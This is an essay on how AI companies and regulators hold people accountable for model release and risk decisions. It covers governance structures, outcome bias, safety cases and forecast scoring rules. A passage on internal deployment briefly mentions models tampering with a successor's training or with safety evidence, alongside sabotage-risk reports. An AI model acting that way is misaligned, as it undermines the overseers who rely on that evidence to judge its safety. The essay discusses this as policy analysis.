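# Designing accountability for people who make AI deployment and risk decisions

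## Deployment and risk decisions, and who answers for them now

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide, several times a year, whether a new model is safe enough to use and to sell. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave its model Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. It means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards, and released it with them.

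Somebody had to judge that those safeguards were enough. Holding the model back would have cost revenue and let rivals gain ground, while releasing it too early could have given attackers a very good tool. The safeguards also used computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. No test can fully settle whether safeguards are enough, so a small number of people have to use their judgment, and what they expect to happen to them afterwards will have some influence on it.

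Psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied how having to answer for a decision affects the person making it, mostly in settings other than AI. It can make the person more careful and more accurate, but it can also lead them to choose whatever will be easiest to defend. Which happens seems to depend on details of the accountability arrangement that companies and legislators often settle without much thought.

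### What accountability consists of

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. It has five parts: who answers, to whom, for what, under which rules, and with what consequences. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has more or less put all five in writing. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, are accountable. They answer to the board of directors, and more loosely to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. They answer for whether a risk assessment is adequate and for the plans based on it. The policy sets the rules. The consequences are the vaguest part. The company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a substantiated breach,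 and beyond that there are the ordinary workplace sanctions of a lost job or a damaged reputation.

Accountability requires both an explanation and the possibility of consequences. A company that publishes its risk assessment is transparent, but it is accountable only if a regulator, a customer or an employee can act on what they read. Penalizing someone without asking for their reasons is punishment rather than accountability.

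The parts also vary independently. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers assess "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a badly mistaken decision could pass. Two companies may therefore both claim to hold their people accountable when one checks whether they followed the steps and the other checks whether they were right. Much of the disagreement in this field is about the "for what" part.

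### The decisions at stake

A risk decision is a judgment about whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally, release or keep running. Release gets most of the attention because it has a date and an announcement. Internal use comes earlier and gets less attention. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate precautions for research in sealed test environments, deployment inside the company, deployment to customers and incident response.

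A model used inside a lab may have the chance to tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence staff use to assess its safety. Anthropic's policy lists both risks. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of its own determination that an internal model poses such risks well beyond those of the models it has already analysed publicly.

Declaring a risk low is also a decision, though it seldom looks like one because nothing happens afterwards. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for the ability to automate AI research. If the model had crossed it, the company's rules at the time would have required a written case identifying the most immediate risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. In the same notice, Anthropic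 conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised. Still, its finding that the model was below the threshold rested partly on people's judgment, which pressure can influence.

Similarly, whoever decides whether an incident is minor also decides how soon the board learns of it. When an Anthropic employee reports a possible breach of the policy, the company investigates. If it finds the report substantiated and the safety risk material, it tells the board promptly. Otherwise, the board learns of the report in a quarterly update.

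Regulators can approve a product, delay a decision on it, or order its withdrawal. Officials sign approvals and withdrawal orders, but often nobody signs a delay, so nobody has to explain why the regulator didn't act on a particular day.

Anyone making these decisions can err by approving something unsafe or by holding back something safe, and the two errors are not equally visible. If an agency clears an unsafe product and it does harm, there are victims and then an inquiry. If the agency holds back a safe one, the people the product would have helped may never know. Inside a company, holding back can be the more visible error, because everyone sees the delayed launch and the rival that shipped first, while a harm may take a year to surface and may never be traced to one model or meeting.

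### When to hold a model back

A small calculation shows how this affects decisions. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 90, in any unit, and needlessly holding back a safe one causes a loss of 10. The other two outcomes cause no loss. If *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, the average loss is 90 × *p* from releasing it and 10 × (1 − *p*) from holding it. Holding has the lower average loss when *p* is greater than 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless hold divided by the sum of the two losses. The figures 90 and 10 are invented, and nobody has trustworthy ones, but the same reasoning applies to other figures.

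An official whom legislators and newspapers will blame 99 times as heavily for harm as for delay has a threshold of 1 ÷ (99 + 1), or 1%, and holds any model with a higher chance of being unsafe. An executive might feel both errors equally, perhaps because a missed launch would be as awkward to explain to investors as an accident. The executive's threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If the evidence puts a model's chance of being unsafe between 1% and 50%, the official will hold it and the executive will release it.

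| Chance that the model is unsafe | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of holding | Cheaper choice | Official's choice | Executive's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45 | 9.95 | Release | Release | Release |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | Release | Hold | Release |
| 30% | 27 | 7 | Hold | Hold | Release |
| 60% | 54 | 4 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The official's mistake is to hold a model with a 5% risk, which wastes 5 units, while the executive's is to release one with a 30% risk, which wastes 20. Four such holds therefore do as much damage as one such release. Which of them does more harm over a career depends on the cases they face. If most models that reach the point of release carry a risk of a few percent, the official could well do more.

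Neither of them needs to be stupid or dishonest. They may agree on the chance of harm, and even that 10% is the right place to draw the line. Each is making a defensive decision, choosing the option that is easiest to justify afterwards over the one they think best. The defensive choice is to hold for the official and to release for the executive, so defensiveness is not the same as caution. More blame for harm is therefore not a general remedy, because it would make the official's decisions worse. It would improve the executive's decisions, but only up to the point where harm weighs nine times as much as delay.

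The calculation takes *p* as given, but it matters who estimates it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how standard risk management separates the analysis of how likely and how severe a harm is from the later decision about whether to accept the risk. In an AI company, the same few people may have the last word on both. An executive who wants to release a model when *p* is 30% doesn't have to defend a 50% threshold to anyone. The executive can instead come to believe that *p* is really 8%, or accept that estimate from a subordinate who knows the executive wants a low number.

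### Who decides at the companies

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for its weak points. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models impose similar risks anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, so presumably the officer decides when this requirement applies.

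The Trust can also check the two deciders by asking for an outside review of a report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions. Changes to the policy go to the board, which consults the Trust. These changes can be large. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the early versions included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, but since February 2026 the firm commitments to delay have applied only in certain situations defined by what competitors do.

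Anthropic's directors can dismiss the chief executive, as at any company. Unusually, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the October 26 registration statement for its planned sale of shares to the public. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

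Most of the remaining power goes to the founders through a single special share, described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A holding company of the seven co-founders will own the share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's power has no expiry date. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist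 Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty.

It is hard to gauge how much the decision-makers at Anthropic have to fear from all this. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board, are two of its seven founders. The trustees could replace a majority of the directors, and that majority could replace Dario. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes from the filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust has a weaker hold on the board than its power over a majority of seats suggests.

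The Trust has also not made full use of its power to appoint directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, before any share sale. The Trust fills four of them, but it had left one vacant since a resignation in May. That left three Trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive breaking ties unless he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the Trust appointed both to the board.

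OpenAI's arrangement looks similar at the most senior level. Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates makes the final decision on a release, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision. Constantin reported that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, so these arrangements may change.

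The board acts through its Safety and Security Committee, which has gained standing over two years. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September 2024, when it also went from making recommendations to having the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. A year later, Fortune (2025) carried an interview with the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, and described a panel of four with authority to halt a release. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. According to the Foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI for the US government, to the committee. He will also be a non-voting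 observer on the commercial company's board.

A committee that can halt a release depends on others to tell it about the risks. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. If the newspaper is right, Kolter's committee can still halt a release but has lost some of its information about the risks.

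The Foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them, and those directors can dismiss Altman. An earlier board dismissed him in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Directors who remember this know that using a power they formally hold can do too much damage to be worthwhile.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published less about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must find the written safety argument adequate before a model with certain dangerous capabilities goes on general release. The company mentions internal councils that may play this role but names no individual. The management of its parent company, Alphabet, can overrule or replace the laboratory's leaders. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of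 the shareholder votes. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or to their delegates. They must be satisfied that staff have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its ordinary investors, unlike Anthropic's, could in principle vote out the board that employs those officers.

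Vagueness on these points is normal in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, at 75%, documented such a post in detail, while Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only published documents, and a company may have clearer lines of authority than it publishes, but outsiders can't use lines of authority they haven't seen to hold anyone accountable.

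### Public bodies

Governments mostly get involved later and less directly. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and those that sign must give their frameworks to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the closest equivalent in AI to a drug regulator withdrawing a medicine. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A fine of that size is small for Anthropic, whose expected valuation is $1.5 trillion, according to KSL.

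Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would begin to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Older agencies have far more practice with similar decisions. A medicines regulator that approves a drug, or an aviation authority that grounds an aircraft, also weighs a harm that everyone would see against a benefit whose absence few would notice. Officials at these agencies have had decades to learn what the public blames them for.

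There are five competing views on what to change. The first is that a company or regulator should judge its people on how they reached a decision, regardless of the outcome. People who care more about results want deciders to make numerical forecasts and be scored on their accuracy. A third group wants one named person to be responsible for each decision, so that responsibility isn't spread across a committee. A fourth group objects to all three approaches, arguing that frightened people hide what they know and that deciders need protection from blame for honest mistakes. A fifth group doubts that a company can ever hold itself to account, and would give outside reviewers the power to stop a decision before it takes effect.

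## The case for judging how a decision was made

Process accountability means judging people on how they made a decision. Its supporters would ask whether an executive who released a model had looked for the evidence that mattered, dealt with the objections and kept to criteria set beforehand. In their view, an executive who did all this did the job properly even if the model later did harm, and one who did not is at fault even if no harm followed.

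### Luck and rare harms

Outcomes depend on luck as well as skill. If harm is nine times as bad as delay, as in the earlier example, releasing a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe is the right decision, but it will still go wrong one time in twenty. A board that dismisses the executive when that happens punishes a good decision, and the next executive will probably hold such models back.

Bad decisions about rare harms often go unnoticed. Suppose a careful executive releases only models with a 2% chance of causing harm, while a careless one accepts 20%. After three releases, the careful executive has a 94% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 51% chance. A director who couldn't tell the two apart beforehand, and then saw one of them make three harmless releases, could be only about 65% sure that this was the careful one. Even that assumes any harm shows up promptly. If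 a company never releases a model, nobody finds out whether holding it back was necessary.

People who expect to be judged by results may also manipulate the results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on how to judge intelligence analysts, gives the example of H. J. Heinz, a food company that paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, which cost the company money. An AI company that paid bonuses for quarters without a serious incident would give its staff a reason to classify serious incidents as minor.

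### Outcome bias

People are bad at allowing for luck when they look back on a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The risk is the same in both versions of the case, but in one the operation succeeds and in the other the man dies. The students rated the decision itself, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for a clearly correct choice whose opposite would be inexcusable. Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

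Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings, but they showed the bias anyway. Each student had seen both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician knew more than the case describes. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment in which participants rated decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, he was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Similarly, a regulator who holds back a model will look worse if a similar one turns out to be harmless elsewhere.

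The bias also affects whom people trust with the next decision. In the last experiment, 111 students read about a classmate who twice chose a deck of cards to draw from, winning $20 for each red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. A classmate who switches away from the unknown deck after losing has learned something from the loss, while one who switches after winning has ignored good news. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them, compared with 3 of 29 for the loser. A company that promotes people based on results could easily make the same mistake.

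In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. They registered their plan in advance and showed each person only one ending, as in real life. The effect was much larger.

| Study | Decision | Scale | Rating after a good outcome | Rating after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician operates | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
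| Baron and Hershey | Patient chooses the operation | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Baron and Hershey | Man gambles on $300 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician operates | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient chooses the operation | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

On this scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered" and 0 means that the decision and its opposite are equally good, so a death moved the physician's rating most of the way from 2 to 0. Most participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 leaned the other way, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. This was a small group judging a single scenario, but the result agrees with the older one.

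In these experiments, the people judging knew everything relevant that the decider had known. Real inquiries seldom start with that knowledge, so a bad outcome is fair evidence that somebody overlooked something, as Baron and Hershey accept. An accident is a good reason to open an inquiry, but once investigators have a full account of what the deciders knew, the accident is no further evidence of whether they decided well. The investigators will still feel that it is. They will probably also overestimate how predictable the accident was, an error called hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. Telling them to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

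### What the view asks for

Before testing a model, a company that took this seriously would write down which results would stop a release, because someone who sees the results first can too easily decide they are good enough. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same order in established risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and compares the risk with them later.

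A company that judged how decisions were made would keep a decision record, written before each decision, that states the evidence, the objections, who is deciding and why. The decision-maker would answer each objection in writing. Anthropic does part of this, since its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal reviewers' comments on each Risk Report along with the decision. But the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to answer each comment, so an objection can reach the board unanswered.

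Later, a panel that doesn't know the outcome would judge the decision from the record. Such a panel is hard to find after an accident that has been in the news. One solution is to give the panel a batch of old files without names or dates, only a few of them about decisions that ended badly. A simpler one is to review a random sample of decisions within weeks, before anyone knows how they turned out. This would also catch people who were careless but lucky. A separate team can investigate the causes of an accident, since that work needs all the facts.

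Anthropic promises to discuss whether its decisions to start using models internally between reports "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information" that has emerged since. Asking this is useful for learning about the risks, but it is a poor way to judge the people who made the decisions because it invites outcome bias.

### Safety cases and the European code

Safety engineers have a standard way to set out such reasons, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers have since started to adapt the method to AI, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

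A safety case for an AI model might begin with the claim that its release will not give amateurs significant help in making a biological weapon. Three narrower claims could support it: filters block dangerous requests, the company will spot and fix ways around the filters before they do much harm, and thieves cannot steal the model and remove the filters. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can challenge a specific one, for instance by pointing out that the testers spent two weeks trying to get past the filters and a determined attacker could spend a year. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show that the model is safe enough.

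The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to this approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk in advance and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. In a report to the AI Office on each model, they must justify that finding in detail and explain how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement may be the most useful, because a regulator can check whether those conditions have arisen without waiting for harm. But the companies choose the levels of risk themselves, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve a report before the model is released.

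### Spies and company directors

American intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis in 2007, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain any change in their judgments. They must also be accurate, but only as far as the available information allows. Tetlock and Mellers read these standards as mainly process accountability. Most of them would suit an AI risk report, although an analyst could meet nearly all of them and still be wrong.

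Company law sets a less demanding standard. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors acted on proper information, in good faith and in the company's interest. Shareholders who want to hold directors liable for a decision that lost money must first rebut that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross carelessness.

The rule can also work against directors whose decision turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in selling the company, even though the price was $55 a share and the shares had been trading at about $38. The directors had agreed to the sale in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the contract.

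The comparison with AI is imperfect because the rule protects directors from shareholders, who chose to invest and can spread their money over many companies. People harmed by an AI model may never have agreed to the risk, so decision-makers at AI companies have a weaker claim to such lenient treatment. A standard closer to the intelligence directive would suit them better.

### When process becomes paperwork

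After *Van Gorkom*, boards began buying formal opinions from investment banks that a price was fair. Some of those opinions improved decisions, but others mainly gave directors something to show a judge. According to the National Academies' guide *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026), transportation officials value a sound process both because it leads to better decisions and because the decision will then stand up to scrutiny from legislators and the press. The guide doesn't seem to address the tension between these motives, which arises because someone who cares mostly about scrutiny is already making defensive decisions.

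The best-documented failure of this kind is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. This danger had been part of the design for decades, and a competent safety case would have caught it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified while giving the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly.

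Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed it was safe treated the safety case as a form to fill in. Something similar happened in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts there, despite formal compliance with the rules.

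A compliance check can also give trivial and serious faults the same weight. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its own policy. The list included finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some tests, which could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. The company judged the risk from both to be minimal, and it deserves some credit for publishing the list. But only the second lapse could have led to a wrong decision about safety.

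Defenders of process reply that the Nimrod safety case was bad process, and that a competent reviewer could have seen this from the file in 2004. They have a point, because unclassified hazards are a fault whether or not an aircraft crashes, and the people who relied on 30 years of safe flying were judging by outcomes. But the independent adviser whose job was to find the faults missed them, and nobody looked hard enough until 14 people had died. Process accountability therefore depends on reviewers who will read the file closely and say when the argument is poor. Whether it improves judgment compared with judging people by results is a question for experiments.

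### When the decider owns the rules

A company can also change its rules and then follow the new ones. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic changed its rules and gave up its general commitment to pause. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models has strong safety measures and its own fall short.

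Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for later models. Its main reason was that a careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. One executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

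The argument about competitors is the main justification for the change. Ambiguity alone would not have required it, because the company says it had applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while reckless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI's analysts were less critical, since they had never thought a pause likely, and they noted that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But they objected that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not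 a Safe AI Company* (2026) attacked the gap between the company's reputation for safety and its race to build AI that improves itself.

Only two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic admitted in its notice about Claude Opus 4.6 that crossing the threshold for automating AI research was becoming hard to rule out. The new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the firm promise of a written case for models that cross it. The Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground, but given the timing, an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it had stopped making sense or because it was about to become inconvenient.

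Defenders of process can say that Anthropic changed its rules openly and gave reasons that others could challenge. GovAI's analysts similarly argue that if the company had kept the promise and then used the footnote to escape it, it would have had a reason to play down the risk from its own models. An open change is better than that, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions the policy governs, still propose the changes that go to the board. The company can also publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A stricter arrangement would require public notice of every change and apply the old rules to any model already under assessment. It would also put someone outside the company in charge of the rules. Anthropic seems to accept this last point, since it wrote in February that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether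 developers' safety arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei later proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development.

On the day that essay appeared, November 30, 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay is some evidence against critics who expected that safety would never again interfere much with the company's business plans. But Anthropic chose to delay and can resume whenever it likes. Unless it states in advance what must be true before training begins, outsiders cannot judge whether six weeks was long enough.

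## The case for scoring people on accuracy

A company can set its criteria in advance, answer every objection in writing and still get the risk badly wrong, and nobody could tell from its files. Supporters of outcome accountability would judge people by results instead. A crude way to do this is to punish whoever approved a model that did harm, but they may only have been unlucky. A more careful way is to ask people for probabilities before the event and then check, over many forecasts, how well those probabilities matched what happened.

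### What good paperwork can hide

Tetlock and Mellers's chapter on intelligence analysts covers the arguments for and against measuring accuracy. One argument for it is that a rough measure with known flaws is far better than none. American agencies grade analysts on how well they follow official standards, in the belief that analysts who follow them make better judgments. That may be true, but Tetlock and Mellers (2011) pointed out in a companion article, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, that the agencies were relying heavily on this belief without evidence. The agencies could have tested it by comparing managers' ratings of each analyst's methods with the analyst's later accuracy. An AI company's board could run the same check on its risk assessments, but only if somebody had scored their accuracy.

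A second argument is that a process that looks sound on paper can hide bad judgment, as the Nimrod case illustrates. People who know that a superior will inspect their methods may put their effort into looking rigorous. Reviewers can miss errors because they think like the author or are afraid of someone senior. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014), Patil, Vieider and Tetlock add that employees can excuse a poor result by saying they followed best practice. People judged on accuracy can't use that excuse, and they are free to depart from the manual when they have a better method.

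The third argument is that a track record can vindicate dissenters. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a safeguard failing at 30% while her colleagues say 2%. They may decide that her methods are sloppy, and if they review those methods, they will probably reach the same conclusion. If safeguards she doubts keep failing, her track record will eventually show that she was right to doubt them. Tetlock and Mellers want organisations to promise dissenters more than enough to make up for the damage to their careers, and compare this with the legal protection of whistleblowers. The weakness of this argument is that one failed safeguard proves little, so she has to keep her job long enough to build a record.

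Attitudes to scoring also depend on trust. Critics of big companies tend to want hiring figures, and critics of state schools want test results, because they suspect that the official procedures are a facade. Outsiders who distrust AI companies have a similar reason to prefer scores. But the people being scored may take it as an insult, and Tetlock and Mellers advise managers to avoid giving that impression.

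### Blame for events and scores for forecasts

Critics blamed the American intelligence agencies first for missing the September 11 attacks and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern accountability ping-pong. After missing a danger, analysts lower their threshold for giving a warning. That produces false alarms, critics complain, and the analysts raise the threshold again. Like the official and the executive in the earlier example, they change which kind of error they make without getting better at telling a real danger from a false one.

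Blame also encourages vague language. Tetlock and Mellers made up a typical estimate about North Korea, full of phrases such as "quite likely" and "raising the possibility". Its author could have defended it whether the regime attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or did nothing new. Readers may take "quite possible" to mean anything from a one in ten to a seven in ten chance. People can't learn from such a forecast because nobody can show that it was wrong.

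Critics can check a probability forecast against what happened, but one event is rarely enough to judge it. If an executive gave each of 20 releases a 5% chance of causing harm and one caused harm, the forecasts were right on average. A board that scores forecasts would see this because it would look at all 20.

### Two ways to keep score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

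Suppose a company makes 20 risk decisions and a harmful event follows two of them. A forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of harm every time gives harm a probability of 0.1 and no harm a probability of 0.9. The score is (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62 for each decision followed by harm and (0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02 for each of the others. The average over the 20 decisions is (2 × 1.62 + 18 × 0.02) ÷ 20, or 0.18.

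The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are again better. A 10% forecast of harm scores 2.30 if harm occurs and 0.11 if it doesn't.

| What the forecaster said | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 40% every time, to be safe from blame | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 1% every time, which was falsely reassuring | 0.196 | 0.47 |
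| 50% for four decisions, including the two harmful ones, and 1% for the rest | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The forecaster who always said 10% was perfectly calibrated, since harm followed 10% of the time, but couldn't tell which decisions were dangerous. The last forecaster in the table could partly tell, and scored much better. A company needs people who can do this, and it can't identify them by looking for clean safety records or tidy documentation.

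The third forecaster, who gives a falsely reassuring 1%, is the worrying one. The Brier penalty for that forecast is only 0.016 higher than for the honest 10%, while the penalty for the defensive 40% is 0.18 higher, because 1% is only nine percentage points too low and 40% is 30 points too high. But understating a risk tenfold is serious in a safety decision. The logarithmic score narrows the difference, with penalties about 0.14 higher than the honest forecast's for the false reassurance and about 0.23 higher for the exaggeration.

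The choice of score also affects how often a less accurate forecaster does better by luck. Suppose every decision carries a 10% risk of a harmful event, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 1%. Over 20 decisions, the forecaster who says 1% gets the better Brier score if there is at most one harmful event, which has a 39% chance. Under the logarithmic score, that forecaster does better only if there are no harmful events, which has a 12% chance. However, the logarithmic score is severe. Anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can repair.

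### Why honesty pays

Both measures are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes that the chance of harm is *q* but says *p*, their expected Brier score is 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 2(*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The second term is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as *p* moves away from *q* in either direction.

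Some sensible-looking measures don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose a company scored people on the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believed a risk was 10% and said so would be off by 18 percentage points on average. They would be off by only 10 if they said 0%, so staff could improve their scores by denying small risks.
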